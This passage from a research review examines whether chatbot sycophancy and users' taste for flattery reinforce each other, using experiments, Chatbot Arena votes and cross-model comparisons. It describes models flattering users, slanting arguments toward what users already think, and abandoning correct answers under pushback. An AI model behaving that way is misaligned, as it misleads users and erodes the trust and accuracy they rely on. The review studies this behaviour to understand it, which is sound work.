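Personal details also increased agreement without anyone voting. The short user profiles made all 14 models more agreeable when they matched the user, but someone else's profile made little difference. A matching profile raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points on average, though by only 0.3 in Claude 4.6 Opus. A long conversation with personal content raised it by around 2 points even when it came from a different user, while a long one about maths, science and coding lowered it by 1.5. Putting a technical conversation between the matching profile and the question cut the profile's average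 effect to about 4 points.

These users were synthetic, and their preferences were more uniform and more obvious than real people's, so the figures probably overstate what happens in everyday use.

### Would people go back to a flatterer?

Votes measure what people think of an answer, but a company also cares whether they return. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel in which most readers of an online forum had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people spent eight turns discussing a real quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot that did one or the other.

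People rated the sycophantic replies about 9–15% higher in quality. In the first experiment and the live chat, they were also 13% more willing to return with similar questions (0.83 and 0.61 points higher, respectively, on a seven-point scale). After the live chat, those who had used the sycophantic chatbot felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship.

In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Participants preferred replies they thought came from a person, but sycophancy again increased trust and willingness to return. This suggests that the liking for agreement isn't peculiar to chatbots, which is what you'd expect if it predates them. A warmer, more human style had no significant effect on willingness to return, so the endorsement seems to have mattered more than the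 tone.

The experiments don't quite show that people like flattery, though. They had no neutral condition, so participants may have been avoiding criticism more than seeking praise. The researchers had tried neutral replies, but readers often took them as approval. Participants also only said whether they would return, which is easier than returning. Each participant saw only one kind of reply.

Cheng and colleagues also measured sycophancy in 11 models, and these results are more open to dispute. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. On 2,000 forum posts where other readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases, compared with 0% for humans. The human figure is zero because the researchers selected only posts with that verdict. Forum readers also have their own norms, and they may be harsher on an anonymous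 stranger than a sensible friend would be. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge the problem of norms and report that the results held up when they used online crowdworkers' judgments instead.

The rates also leave out answers that neither clearly endorsed nor clearly rejected what the user did. For general advice, the median model's rate was based on 885 answers to a set of 3,027 questions. If the models stayed neutral on most of the rest, they took the user's side less often than the rate suggests. Endorsing more actions than the average person does also isn't necessarily sycophantic, since the average person may be too critical. None of this affects the experiments much, because they compared people's reactions to two kinds of reply, regardless of how often models give each kind.

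### How fixed is the liking?

People evidently liked agreement before flattering models existed, which supports exploitation as the origin of the flattery but doesn't show how it developed afterwards. The strength of this preference varies between settings, but that is compatible with exploitation, because people could respond to flattery one way as users and another as annotators, and keep doing so for the rest of their lives. Exploitation requires only that flattery itself doesn't change those responses. The variation does rule out a single human bias of a fixed size. The bias is strong in Chatbot Arena votes about moral quarrels and hardly present in Community Alignment, so how much bias there is to exploit depends on which data a company trains on.

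This also makes it hard to detect change by comparing old votes with new ones. The papers on HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment appeared in 2022, 2024 and 2026, and the gap in favour of agreement fell from 10.6 to 8.6 to 1.5 points. Growing resistance to flattery could explain the drop, but the raters, instructions, questions and models also changed, and any of these could account for it.

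There are some hints that a person's liking for flattery can change. Chan and Sengupta found that flattery had a bigger effect on people who had just written about something they wanted to change in their personality than on people who had written about a trait they valued. Flattery is reassuring, so a chatbot's praise might make its users want less of it, or it might make them more dependent on it. Both are guesses, since the experiment involved a brief writing exercise and not months of praise.

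Cheng and colleagues' data offer a weak test of whether experience with AI changes how people respond to flattery. None of the traits they examined, including how much people used AI, significantly changed the effect of sycophancy on trust or willingness to return. If ordinary use had greatly strengthened the taste for flattery, heavy users should have favoured the flattering replies noticeably more than light users did. The study could easily have missed a modest increase, though, because detecting a difference between two effects takes far more people than detecting either effect. Participants had also chosen how much to use AI, which could skew the comparison.

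## Does using flattering AI change what people want?

Researchers have begun to randomly assign people to chatbots and follow them for weeks. People in these trials change in several ways at once, and some of those changes couldn't make user tastes and model behaviour escalate each other.

### Four changes that look alike

Suppose the woman whose chatbot praised her unfinished short story has now used it every day for six months. She may believe she writes better than she does. Her standards may have risen, so an answer that would once have impressed her now seems thin. She may enjoy the praise more than she used to, or less. She may also want it more, and open the chatbot on evenings when she would once have called a friend.

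People usually want more of what they enjoy, but they can also want more of something they no longer enjoy, as when they keep scrolling through a phone after it stops being fun. The votes companies collect on answers mostly measure enjoyment, while return visits and renewed subscriptions mostly measure wanting. A lasting change in either could contribute to the feedback loop between user tastes and model behaviour. A change in users' standards couldn't do so through comparisons of two answers, because a stricter rater marks both down. The effect of a change in beliefs is less clear.

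### Firmer beliefs

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, explain how a chatbot can make someone surer of a mistake even if she has no wish to hear that she is right. In their example, a player sees the numbers 2-4-6 and has to work out the rule behind them, which is that all three are even. She guesses "even numbers that go up by two" and tells the chatbot, which offers 8-10-12 as another example that fits her guess.

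The example 8-10-12 fits her guess, so she takes it as evidence. As an illustration, consider rising sequences of three numbers up to 20. Only 8 fit her rule, while 120 fit the true rule, which requires only that the numbers be even. If the chatbot had picked an example at random, 8-10-12 would be 15 times as likely under her rule as under the true one. If she initially thought the two rules equally likely, she should now be 94% sure of her own, and 99.6% sure after a second such example. Her arithmetic is right, but she wrongly assumes that the chatbot chose its examples without regard to her guess.

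Batista and Griffiths had 557 people play three rounds with a chatbot, trying to find the rule behind number sequences. When the sequences came from a prepared list of random even numbers, 29.5% of players found the rule. With ordinary GPT-5.1, only 5.9% did, about the same as the 8.4% who succeeded with a version told to confirm their guesses. The ordinary chatbot also inflated players' confidence about as much as overtly sycophantic versions did. With a version told to praise players warmly, but given no instructions about which sequences to choose, 11.8% found the rule. The choice of sequences therefore seems to have done more harm than the compliments. Choosing sequences this way is close to sycophancy but not quite the same, since 8-10-12 neither praises the player nor tells her she is right.

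Firmer beliefs could still affect training. Someone who has become certain that muscle turns into fat will vote more often for answers that say so, even if she likes agreement no more than before. The next model would endorse the belief more often, and the voting data would look the same as if users had developed a stronger taste for flattery. This loop is probably weaker than one driven by taste, because a belief about muscle affects only votes on answers about muscle.

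If flattery gave people a generally inflated opinion of themselves, it would affect more than their view of one situation. The best evidence on this comes from the three-week trial in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, in which 1,364 people either discussed personal problems with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot or used none. The sycophantic chatbot agreed with and supported the user's views, while the neutral one set out several perspectives without taking sides. By the end, users of the sycophantic chatbot did not rate themselves significantly higher compared with the average person than users of the neutral one did, and they scored no differently on intellectual humility. Cheng and colleagues did find that people felt more in the right about a quarrel after a sycophantic conversation about it, but they measured only beliefs about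 that quarrel, straight after the conversation.

### Higher standards

Users often complain that a chatbot has got worse, sometimes because the company has changed it and sometimes because they have changed themselves. Chen and colleagues separated the two using Chatbot Arena votes on frozen models. These model versions stay the same, so any shift in verdicts on them must come from something else. They analysed 1,260,967 blind votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024. Voters could choose a winner, declare a tie or say that both answers were bad.

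To see what that option measures, let $q_A$ and $q_B$ be the quality of the two answers as the voter sees them, and $r$ the lowest quality she will accept. She rejects both when

$$\max(q_A, q_B) < r$$

and otherwise picks the better one, if she can tell them apart. Raising $r$ produces more rejections without changing which answer she thinks is better.

The votes followed this pattern closely. For the same pair of frozen models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an average of 17.1%. Fourteen pairs received many votes in both 2023 and 2024, and the share rose in all of them, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. But when voters did pick a winner in 2024, they picked the stronger model about two-thirds of the time, with no trend at all. (In 2023 the stronger model's share had dipped, when there were few votes on a small set of early models.)

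Changes in who was voting can't explain the whole rise. Chen and colleagues used an identifier based on network address to follow some voters for at least a month, and those voters' verdicts grew harsher by 1.90 points a month. Newcomers' first recorded votes were also 1.25 points more likely to reject both answers for each month later that they arrived. The rise remained after controlling for the type and difficulty of the question and for changes to the website. Chen and colleagues think people judge an unchanged model against everything else they have tried, which kept improving.

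The steady ranking can't show whether voters' taste for flattery changed. The public log contains no questions or answers, so nobody can tell from it which answer was more agreeable. Suppose the stronger model wins 66% of votes in every pair, and is the more agreeable model in half of the pairs and the less agreeable one in the rest. If voters came to like agreement more, its share might rise to 71% in the pairs where it is more agreeable and fall to 61% in the others, which would leave the average at 66%.

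The rise in rejections also doesn't show that people were growing tired of flattery. Voters may have raised their standards, or they may have read more closely and noticed more faults, and the votes can't be used to tell which. Flattery could be one of those faults. If it had been the main one, though, rejections should have risen much faster for some models than for others, and mostly they didn't. For each frequently judged model, Chen and colleagues subtracted the monthly changes seen in pairs that didn't include it, which reduced the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. The data also end eight months before the GPT-4o update that made flattery a public complaint.

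Rising standards could also increase flattery, even if nobody's taste for it changes. Users give a thumbs-up to a single answer rather than comparing two, so as their standards rise, a company that doesn't change its model should expect fewer thumbs-ups each year. Its managers may think something has gone wrong. If praising users is the easiest way to win back those ratings, the next model may flatter more.

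### How steady are people's judgments?

People sometimes change their answers for no particular reason, so a shift of a few points may not mean that their preferences have changed. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney. They repeated six of the comparisons, twice in each session, and analysed answers from 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. On average, people departed from their own usual answer 6–20% of the time, most often on the hard cases. Choosing a kidney patient is very different from choosing between two chatbot replies, but both require a quick judgment that people may never have made before.

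The changes weren't all random. Some participants seemed to consider fewer of the patients' features as they went on. If raters of chatbots do the same, they might rely on whatever is easiest to judge, such as tone, which would probably favour flattering answers.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that some ratings express no preference, because people asked for an opinion will often make one up. In data on how harmful people find various prompts, removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts and moved the average rating by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. If these raters' inconsistency were pure noise, removing them should have changed the averages much less, so they must have leaned in a particular direction.

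In tests of changing taste, random answers make real changes look smaller. If a fifth of a person's choices are coin flips, someone who truly prefers agreement 62% of the time will appear to prefer it about 60% of the time, and a true rise to 70% will appear as 66%. Tiredness is a more serious problem because it can make a steady preference appear to fall. If the share of coin flips grows from one-fifth to two-fifths while the true preference stays at 70%, the measured preference drops from 66% to 62%, which looks like growing resistance to flattery. A comparison group that does the same amount of rating should tire equally and so reveal the problem.

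In *Tailored to you*, a 2026 Google DeepMind study, 992 people asked a chatbot for advice every day for five days, with or without personalised answers. Several of the changes over time came mainly from using a chatbot repeatedly, whether or not it was personalised, which suggests how much a comparison group can matter.

### Does the pleasure wear off?

The most detailed evidence on enjoyment over time concerns relationship-seeking, a trait related to sycophancy. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, studied chatbots that joke, claim feelings and experiences, and confide in the user, as if they want a relationship. A chatbot can have either trait without the other. It might say it has missed you and then tell you that your business plan is hopeless, or it might be cold but agree with everything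 you write. The two traits may well occur together in real products, but the results for one needn't hold for the other.

The researchers controlled the trait with a steering vector, a pattern of numbers they added to or subtracted from the model's internal activity while it wrote. This gave five versions of one chatbot, ranging from distant and formal to intensely friendly, with the unaltered model in between. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one version for 5–10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. In a second trial, 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

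After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the distant ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Ratings fell by about 0.17 points per conversation for the relationship-seeking versions and rose by 0.19 for the distant ones, so slightly more than half of the narrowing came from people finding the distant versions more engaging. Anyone who collected only first impressions, as preference training usually does, would have overestimated how much people go on enjoying the relationship-seeking versions.

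This may be habituation rather than resistance. People get used to nearly everything pleasant, and the pleasure often returns after a break. By contrast, a female cricket's evolved resistance doesn't fade after a month away from males. If users' enjoyment recovered after a break, a company that collected new votes from returning users would find their tastes unchanged. Each participant also judged only one version. Someone who finds a friendly chatbot less charming than in the first week may still prefer it to a distant one when she sees both, and training on comparisons uses that kind of direct choice.

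The three-week trial tested sycophancy itself, and its appeal held up better. People had 12 conversations about problems they chose from a list, most of which involved doing something possibly unwise, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship. Throughout, they found the sycophantic chatbot more helpful than the neutral one and felt better after talking to it. Most of these ratings stayed flat or fell slightly over the three weeks.

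One rating, how well people felt their chatbot understood them, rose over time, and it rose more steeply with the sycophantic version than with the neutral one. The chatbots kept no memory of earlier conversations, so they can't have been getting to know people better. Kirk and colleagues found the reverse. People in their trial felt less understood as the weeks went by, especially by the relationship-seeking versions. The trials used different models, topics and countries, and it's hard to say which of these differences matters, but findings about friendly chatbots evidently can't simply be applied to sycophantic ones.

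### The amount of agreement people like best

In Kirk and colleagues' trial, enjoyment and attachment both peaked at the moderately friendly setting and fell at the friendliest one. You would expect this pattern if people have a bliss point, a level of friendliness they like best.

Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, found a similar pattern for agreement. About a thousand people read descriptions of conflicts at work or in private life, followed by replies at one of five levels: critical, neutral, mildly supportive, sycophantic or gushing. Readers could tell the levels apart. Their trust in the chatbot and their view of its competence peaked at the neutral or mildly supportive replies. Perceived warmth mostly did too, except in personal conflicts about relationships, where it rose again for the gushing replies.

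Cheng and colleagues' participants, by contrast, trusted sycophantic replies more. But they compared them only with critical replies, which Yu and Rau's participants also trusted less than mildly supportive ones. The results may also differ because Yu and Rau's participants were something like onlookers, judging replies to conflicts that the researchers had supplied. Chan and Sengupta's work suggests that onlookers warm to flattery less readily than its targets do.

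People talking to a chatbot themselves also seemed to gain little from extra flattery. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave one model four sets of instructions. On a test of agreement with users' stated views, the "objective" version agreed 54.8% of the time, the ordinary version 71.7%, and the most sycophantic version 89.5%. About 200 people then discussed policy questions with one of the four versions, and about 200 others got feedback on emails they had written. Participants rated the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the rest, but they did not rate the sycophantic versions significantly higher than the ordinary one.

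Ordinary chatbots may therefore already be near the amount of agreement that people like best, but the evidence is thin. With about 50 people per version in each study, Naveed and Fain could reliably detect only differences of more than half a standard deviation. In Gordon's research, flattery between people had an average effect of 0.31, so Naveed and Fain could easily have missed a real but modest liking for extra flattery.

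None of this shows whether months of flattery move the bliss point, the amount of flattery a person likes best. If a mildly supportive reply that pleases someone today seems cold to her next year, the limit on flattery will rise with her taste.

### Wanting more

People enjoyed Kirk and colleagues' relationship-seeking chatbots less over time but grew more attached to them. Each week, participants rated how sad they felt when the conversations ended. They felt sadder with the relationship-seeking versions than with the distant ones, by an average of 6 points out of 100, and their sadness increased faster. But sadness increased for every version, mostly in the last week, when people knew they were about to lose daily access.

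At the end, people who had used the relationship-seeking versions were also more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, by 5.8 points after adjusting for how inclined they were at the start. In the single-conversation trial, there was no significant difference a month later. So repeated use seems to matter, as it must if exposure and demand reinforce each other.

Participants' responses varied a lot around the averages. For 45% of participants, liking and wanting rose together. For 23%, wanting rose while liking fell, which the researchers treat as a warning sign of dependence. They estimate that for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a distant one, one more would show this pattern. If flattery had the same effect, these users would be most at risk of the personal loops that a chatbot's memory makes possible.

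The three-week trial used a different measure of what people want. It asked them whether they would take a personal problem to their assigned chatbot or to close friends and family. People in the sycophantic group still leaned towards friends and family, but by 0.37 points less on a seven-point scale than people in the neutral group. The difference appeared early and persisted throughout the trial.

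Exploitation explains this quite well. People met a chatbot that gave them something they already liked, realised this within a few days, and said they would go back to it. A runaway should have produced a widening difference. Any widening may have been too small to see, since a difference of 0.37 points was only just large enough to detect, and three weeks is a short time. But although people felt increasingly understood, their preference for the chatbot's advice did not visibly grow.

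Participants were also rating their own chatbot, so the two groups rated different products, and the gap between their ratings may not reflect any change in taste.

In the same research, a different group of 500 participants had three exchanges with each of three unlabelled chatbots. Asked which one they most wanted to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, well above the third expected by chance. They tended to say that it understood them best, but were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. The result shows the taste that people brought with them, as does the choice that *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* offered after a conversation. Nobody had used the chatbots for long enough to show whether flattery had changed that taste.

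Preferences shift much more when the choice is between AI and people. In one experiment in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, run with OpenAI, 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The share who would choose to discuss personal issues with AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share who would choose a person fell from 82.1% to 76.5% (participants could choose both). The shift towards AI was 11.6 points among those assigned to personal topics and 9.5 among those free to talk about anything. Preferences hardly changed among those assigned to impersonal topics.

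Every participant used ChatGPT, so we can't tell from the experiment whether a plainer chatbot would have had the same effect. The chatbot's behaviour may have mattered, since people whose feelings it validated more often were more likely to choose AI at the end, even after adjusting for their choice at the start. Each additional standard deviation of validation went with roughly twice the odds. But validating someone's feelings isn't necessarily sycophantic, and people who were warming to AI may have confided more and so received more sympathy. People who turn to AI more often will be exposed to more flattery and perhaps cast more votes, but that is a change in how much they use chatbots, not in which chatbot they prefer.

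*LLMs as Oracles* (2026) reports a three-week study of how often people asked a chatbot subjective questions about themselves and their lives. The study does not provide good evidence that flattery increases dependence, because the trends in such use were practically the same for people with a sycophantic chatbot and those with a balanced one ($p = 0.99$ for the difference). Use rose in both groups, but only the sycophantic group's rise was statistically significant by itself, because the balanced group's use rose less steadily.

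Most of this evidence also consists of what people say they will want. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen (2026) studied 1,396 people who said how much seven qualities of an answer mattered to them and then rated a total of 29,347 answers. Their relative priorities didn't predict how much they rewarded length, for example. Their written feedback predicted this better, since people who asked for shorter answers did give length less weight. A general statement about wanting AI companionship may be a similarly poor predictor of what someone will reward in a particular answer.

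Kirk and colleagues therefore included a test of behaviour. At the end of the study, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to their chatbot, and 44% did. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month of conversations as after a single conversation, although the researchers hadn't assigned people to the two trials at random. But people were not significantly more likely to say goodbye to the relationship-seeking versions than to the distant ones, so the result is better evidence of growing attachment to chatbots in general than of an effect of friendliness.

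### Users who see through it

Some users dislike flattery. For *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) searched a large Reddit forum about ChatGPT for posts from the second half of 2025, using 73 words related to sycophancy, and collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments. They paraphrase one user as screaming inside at every reply that opened by admiring the question.

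Users had devised their own tests for flattery. Some proposed a bad business idea to see whether the chatbot would object, or asked about their own work while pretending to be someone else. Others put the same question to a rival chatbot, or noticed that the answer reversed when they changed the wording. Many who caught the chatbot flattering them told it to adopt a more critical persona or reworded their requests.

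You would expect people who resist flattery to use these defences, but the posts can't show that resistance is growing. The researchers looked for people discussing flattery, and people who are happy with it have less reason to post. Some users in the same forum wanted affirmation, particularly those who were isolated or dealing with trauma or poor mental health. Noticing flattery also doesn't always stop it from working, as Chan and Sengupta found with the department store leaflet.

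Even if some users do resist flattery, their resistance might not change the next model. A user who tells her chatbot to be blunt, and then gives its blunt replies a thumbs-up, is rewarding it for following instructions. The company may learn from her votes only that people like bluntness when they ask for it, not how the chatbot should treat everyone else. Because her instruction has stopped the flattery, she also has no flattering replies to vote down, so her dislike of them doesn't show up in the data.

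### When liking and wanting pull apart

If the results for relationship-seeking chatbots carried over to flattery, people would enjoy it less over time but want more of it. Resistance predicts the falling enjoyment, and runaway predicts the growing demand. Which of the two shaped the next model would depend on which one the company measured.

Suppose that flattery rises by 10 points, and that people come to enjoy it less but want it more. In this invented example, a company that trained only on ratings of answers would cut flattery by 3 points in the next round, while one that trained only on return visits would add 5. A company that gave ratings four-fifths of the weight and return visits the rest would cut it by 1.4 points, and one that reversed those weights would add 3.4. The same users could therefore push one company's chatbot towards candour and another's towards flattery. Neither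 of these mixed cases is a runaway, because the loop gains are about −0.1 and 0.3, so each change is smaller than the one before.

The sizes of these effects are unknown for flattery. None of these trials had people use either a flattering or a plain chatbot for weeks and then had them all choose between the same pairs of answers. The closest evidence, from the three-week trial, is consistent with a preference that already existed and changed little. But three weeks is short, and the participants were adults who had formed their ideas of friendship and good advice long before they used a chatbot. A teenager who has confided in one since age twelve might respond quite differently.

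## Are models becoming more flattering, and do users ask for more?

If user tastes and model behaviour are escalating each other, newer models should flatter more than older ones, or users should want more flattery than companies now give them. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, the economists John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann looked for both patterns and found evidence for neither. But their evidence comes mostly from advice about money and policy, and chatbots have become friendlier over some of the same years.

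### Arguments for what the user already thinks

In March 2026, Conlon and Schwardmann had 1,510 American adults each make ten decisions, drawn at random from a set of 30. In one, participants had $3 and could send any part of it to a stranger. The amount they sent would double, but had a 10% chance of getting lost. Others concerned investments, tax, or a policy that would raise both incomes and prices.

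Participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided straight away or discussed the choice with a chatbot for about three minutes. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o or the newer GPT-5.2. A baseline version had instructions that imitated an ordinary product such as ChatGPT. A more sycophantic version was also instructed to help participants feel confident in the way they were leaning.

The researchers listed 201 arguments for and against the choices and had another model record which ones came up. The baseline chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the participant's leaning, and the more sycophantic chatbot was 59 points more likely. In an average conversation, 62% of the baseline chatbot's arguments were on the participant's side, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic one. The baseline chatbot favoured the participant's leaning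 in 28 of the 30 decisions. Some of this slant may be reasonable, since a person's leaning reveals something about what they value. But the slant also appeared in questions with a correct answer, such as how much tax someone owes.

### Has the slant grown?

The researchers then sent 60 standard opening messages, one for each leaning in each decision, to 102 other models from 17 companies. The models included several GPT, Claude and Gemini models current in September 2026. Every model gave more supporting arguments than opposing ones. About three-quarters were less sycophantic than the baseline chatbot, and all were less sycophantic than the version with the extra instruction.

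The first few models in the series were somewhat less sycophantic than later ones, but there has been no significant trend since 2024. The estimated change in the share of supporting arguments is a fall of 0.24 percentage points a year. Separate ratings of how much the models agreed with and flattered the user show no significant trend either.

A study can also find no trend because it is too imprecise to detect one. Judging from the published p-value, the margin of error is about 1.6 points a year, so a rise of up to about 1.4 points a year is still possible. At that rate, it would take about 11 years to get from the baseline chatbot's 62% to the more sycophantic chatbot's 77%, so any runaway escalation on this measure would be very slow. Models have not reached a ceiling, since one extra instruction made GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 much more sycophantic.

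The comparison has some weaknesses. About 27% of the responses contained no argument for either side, and the researchers scored these as evenly balanced, which could make a real trend look smaller. They also had to switch to a newer AI judge for models added after April 2026. If the new judge counts arguments differently, it could hide a recent change or create a false one. The comparison also gives every model equal weight, regardless of how many people use it.

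More importantly, none of the 60 messages is a request for an opinion on a short story or a quarrel with a sister, so a model could have started praising people's writing much more without scoring higher here.

Results for individual models also depend on the measure. Claude Fable 5 scored about zero in ordinary conversation on the Pander Score, which tracks how far a model's expressed confidence moves with the user's. Its successor, Claude Fable 5.1, was among the models that gave more supporting than opposing arguments in Conlon and Schwardmann's study. The two results are compatible, since a model's expressed confidence can be the same for everyone while its arguments still suit the person asking.

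Smaller comparisons don't show a steady rise either. In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) tested three generations of Google's Gemini on 350 prompts designed to provoke bad answers, and scored sycophancy from 1 to 5. Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 1.43 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview 1.42. The 2.5 generation between them was markedly more sycophantic, so comparing only two consecutive generations would have shown just the rise or just the fall. Flash and Pro are different product lines, so the first and last scores aren't a clean comparison of generations.

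*Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini agreed with users' stances much less often than earlier systems such as ChatGPT-3.5. But they also took a neutral position much more often. The drop in agreement doesn't necessarily mean they were more candid, since a model can avoid agreeing with a user by avoiding the question. All of these models are now well out of date.

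### Friendlier models, but not more sycophantic ones?

Kirk and colleagues found a clear rise in relationship-seeking. They gave the same 100 prompts to 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and had GPT-4.1 score each answer from 1 to 10. The average rose by 0.95 points a year (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 1.21), which is a big change on that scale.

When Kirk and colleagues steered one model to be friendlier, it also became more sycophantic. Its average sycophancy score rose from 36.9% at the most distant setting they tested to 88.6% at the friendliest. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* also links warmth to sycophancy. That study compared models' answers to the same questions with and without a user's mistaken belief, so that errors the models would have made anyway didn't count as sycophancy.

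In the steered model, one unit of steering raised the relationship-seeking score by 2.39 points and sycophancy by about 17 percentage points. If released models followed the same pattern, a yearly rise of 0.95 points in relationship-seeking would, by a rough calculation, have increased sycophancy by about 7 percentage points each year. Conlon and Schwardmann found no such increase, although they used a different scale.

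Dates may explain part of the discrepancy. Kirk and colleagues' series begins in 2023, and the earliest models in the other comparison were also less sycophantic than later ones. Some of the rise in friendliness may therefore have happened before the period when sycophancy was flat. Kirk and colleagues' series also ends in 2025, so it provides less evidence about how companies responded to the GPT-4o episode in April of that year.

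The prompts differed as well. Some of Kirk and colleagues' test scenarios had a user seeking emotional support, which gives a model plenty of chances to be friendly. Conlon and Schwardmann told models to keep their answers to around two sentences, on subjects such as savings and carbon offsets. The length limit probably doesn't explain the difference in results, though. When they removed it from the baseline chatbot's instructions, the answers doubled in length but were no more slanted.

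The most likely explanation is that companies have been treating sycophancy and friendliness differently. After the April 2025 update, OpenAI promised in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* to change its training and its models' standing instructions to steer them away from sycophancy. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), which tested 106 models, cites a document describing a training reward aimed specifically at sycophancy. Friendliness has caused less concern. If companies have been reducing sycophancy while friendliness or user feedback increased it, the flat trend in sycophancy reflects their efforts as well as users' tastes.

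The rise in friendliness could have happened without any change in users' tastes. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the median model released in 2025 was about as friendly as their steered model at a setting of 0.28, while people in their trial responded best to 0.5. Companies could have been moving towards a fixed preference they hadn't yet reached. If models went well past 0.5 and people then liked those models best, that would be stronger evidence that user tastes and model behaviour escalate each other.

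### Do people want more than they get?

After each conversation, Conlon and Schwardmann's participants rated how useful and enjoyable it was, then chose whether to talk to the same chatbot again. The table shows the effects of extra sycophancy and of using GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-4o.

| Measure | Average | Effect of extra sycophancy | Effect of the newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness (1–5) | 3.52 | −0.07 | +0.18 |
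| Enjoyment (1–5) | 3.51 | −0.03 | +0.12 |
| Wanted the same chatbot again | 65% | −1.5 points | +5.6 points |

The effects of extra sycophancy are tiny, and the one on demand is only weakly significant ($p < 0.10$), so it doesn't establish that people disliked the more sycophantic chatbot. But a substantial increase in demand is very unlikely, because the upper end of the estimate's 95% confidence interval is only about 0.1 points. Giving these people the newer model would have been a much better way to bring them back than giving them a more flattering one.

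One reason may be that praise becomes less informative as it becomes more common. Suppose half of a user's plans are good, and her chatbot endorses 90% of the good ones and 60% of the bad ones. If she knows this, an endorsement should raise her confidence in a plan from 50% to 60%, and an objection should lower it to 20%. If the chatbot starts endorsing 90% of the bad plans too, an endorsement should leave her confidence at 50%. She may then find the chatbot less useful, even if she enjoys praise as much as ever.

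In Reddit posts that Noshin and colleagues collected, some ChatGPT users complained that feedback became meaningless once the chatbot would validate any position, because they no longer knew which answers to believe.

The decisions in the experiment also suggest that people allow for some slant. The baseline chatbot brought the decisions of people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. With the more sycophantic chatbot, the gap was about the same as with no chatbot. Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push such people further apart. Conlon and Schwardmann think that people learn something from the arguments and discount the slant they expect, but don't fully discount an unusually large one.

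People who used AI at least weekly moved closer together than people who used it less, which fits this explanation. If experience teaches users to discount flattery, it could limit escalation even if they still like flattery as much as before. However, frequent users may differ from other people in many ways, including how well they ask questions.

### Four levels of sycophancy

Naveed and Fain's four versions of GPT-5.4-mini cover a wider range, up to one instructed never to tell users they were wrong. The table shows each version's test results and its ratings from the policy discussions. The last two columns show how much higher participants rated each version than the objective one on five-point scales, after statistical adjustment.

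| Version | Correct answers after repeated pushback | Backs both sides of the same quarrel | Respect | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | 19.4% | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary | 59.6% | 24.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | 40.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Very sycophantic | 8.7% | 62.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

The ratings rise sharply between the objective and ordinary versions and then stay roughly level, while accuracy under pushback falls from 60% to 9%. Participants didn't knowingly accept this loss of accuracy, because the researchers measured it on separate factual questions. But a company that looked only at user ratings would have had little warning that the very sycophantic version gave up almost every correct answer when challenged.

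On some measures, the ordinary version was already as flattering as the two sycophantic versions. When a user said she really liked a piece of work, the ordinary version gave more positive feedback than it otherwise would in 95% of comparisons, excluding ties. Both sycophantic versions did this slightly less often. Extra praise may therefore have done little to please users more.

The low ratings for the objective version are harder to interpret because it was also told to be brief and to skip unnecessary praise. Participants may have disliked its manner more than its disagreement, and Naveed and Fain say their study can't separate the two. An equally candid but warmer version might have scored as well as the ordinary one.

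People who got feedback on their emails from the objective version added about 15 words to their drafts, compared with 9 for those who used the ordinary version, but the final emails didn't detectably differ in quality. Writing a complaint about the wrong headphones may be too easy for candid feedback to make much difference.

### What a bliss point would mean for runaway

Both experiments fit the idea that people have a bliss point. A simple way to write this is

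$$\text{satisfaction} = \text{maximum} - k(s - b)^2$$

where $s$ is how much a chatbot flatters, $b$ is the user's bliss point, and $k$ is how quickly satisfaction falls as the two move apart. Well below $b$, extra flattery pleases people a lot. Close to $b$, it makes almost no difference, and above $b$ it puts them off. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already be close to this point.

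This also helps to reconcile Conlon and Schwardmann's results with those of Cheng and colleagues. Conlon and Schwardmann made an ordinary chatbot more flattering, while the critical chatbot in Cheng and colleagues' study probably flattered people much less than most of them would like.

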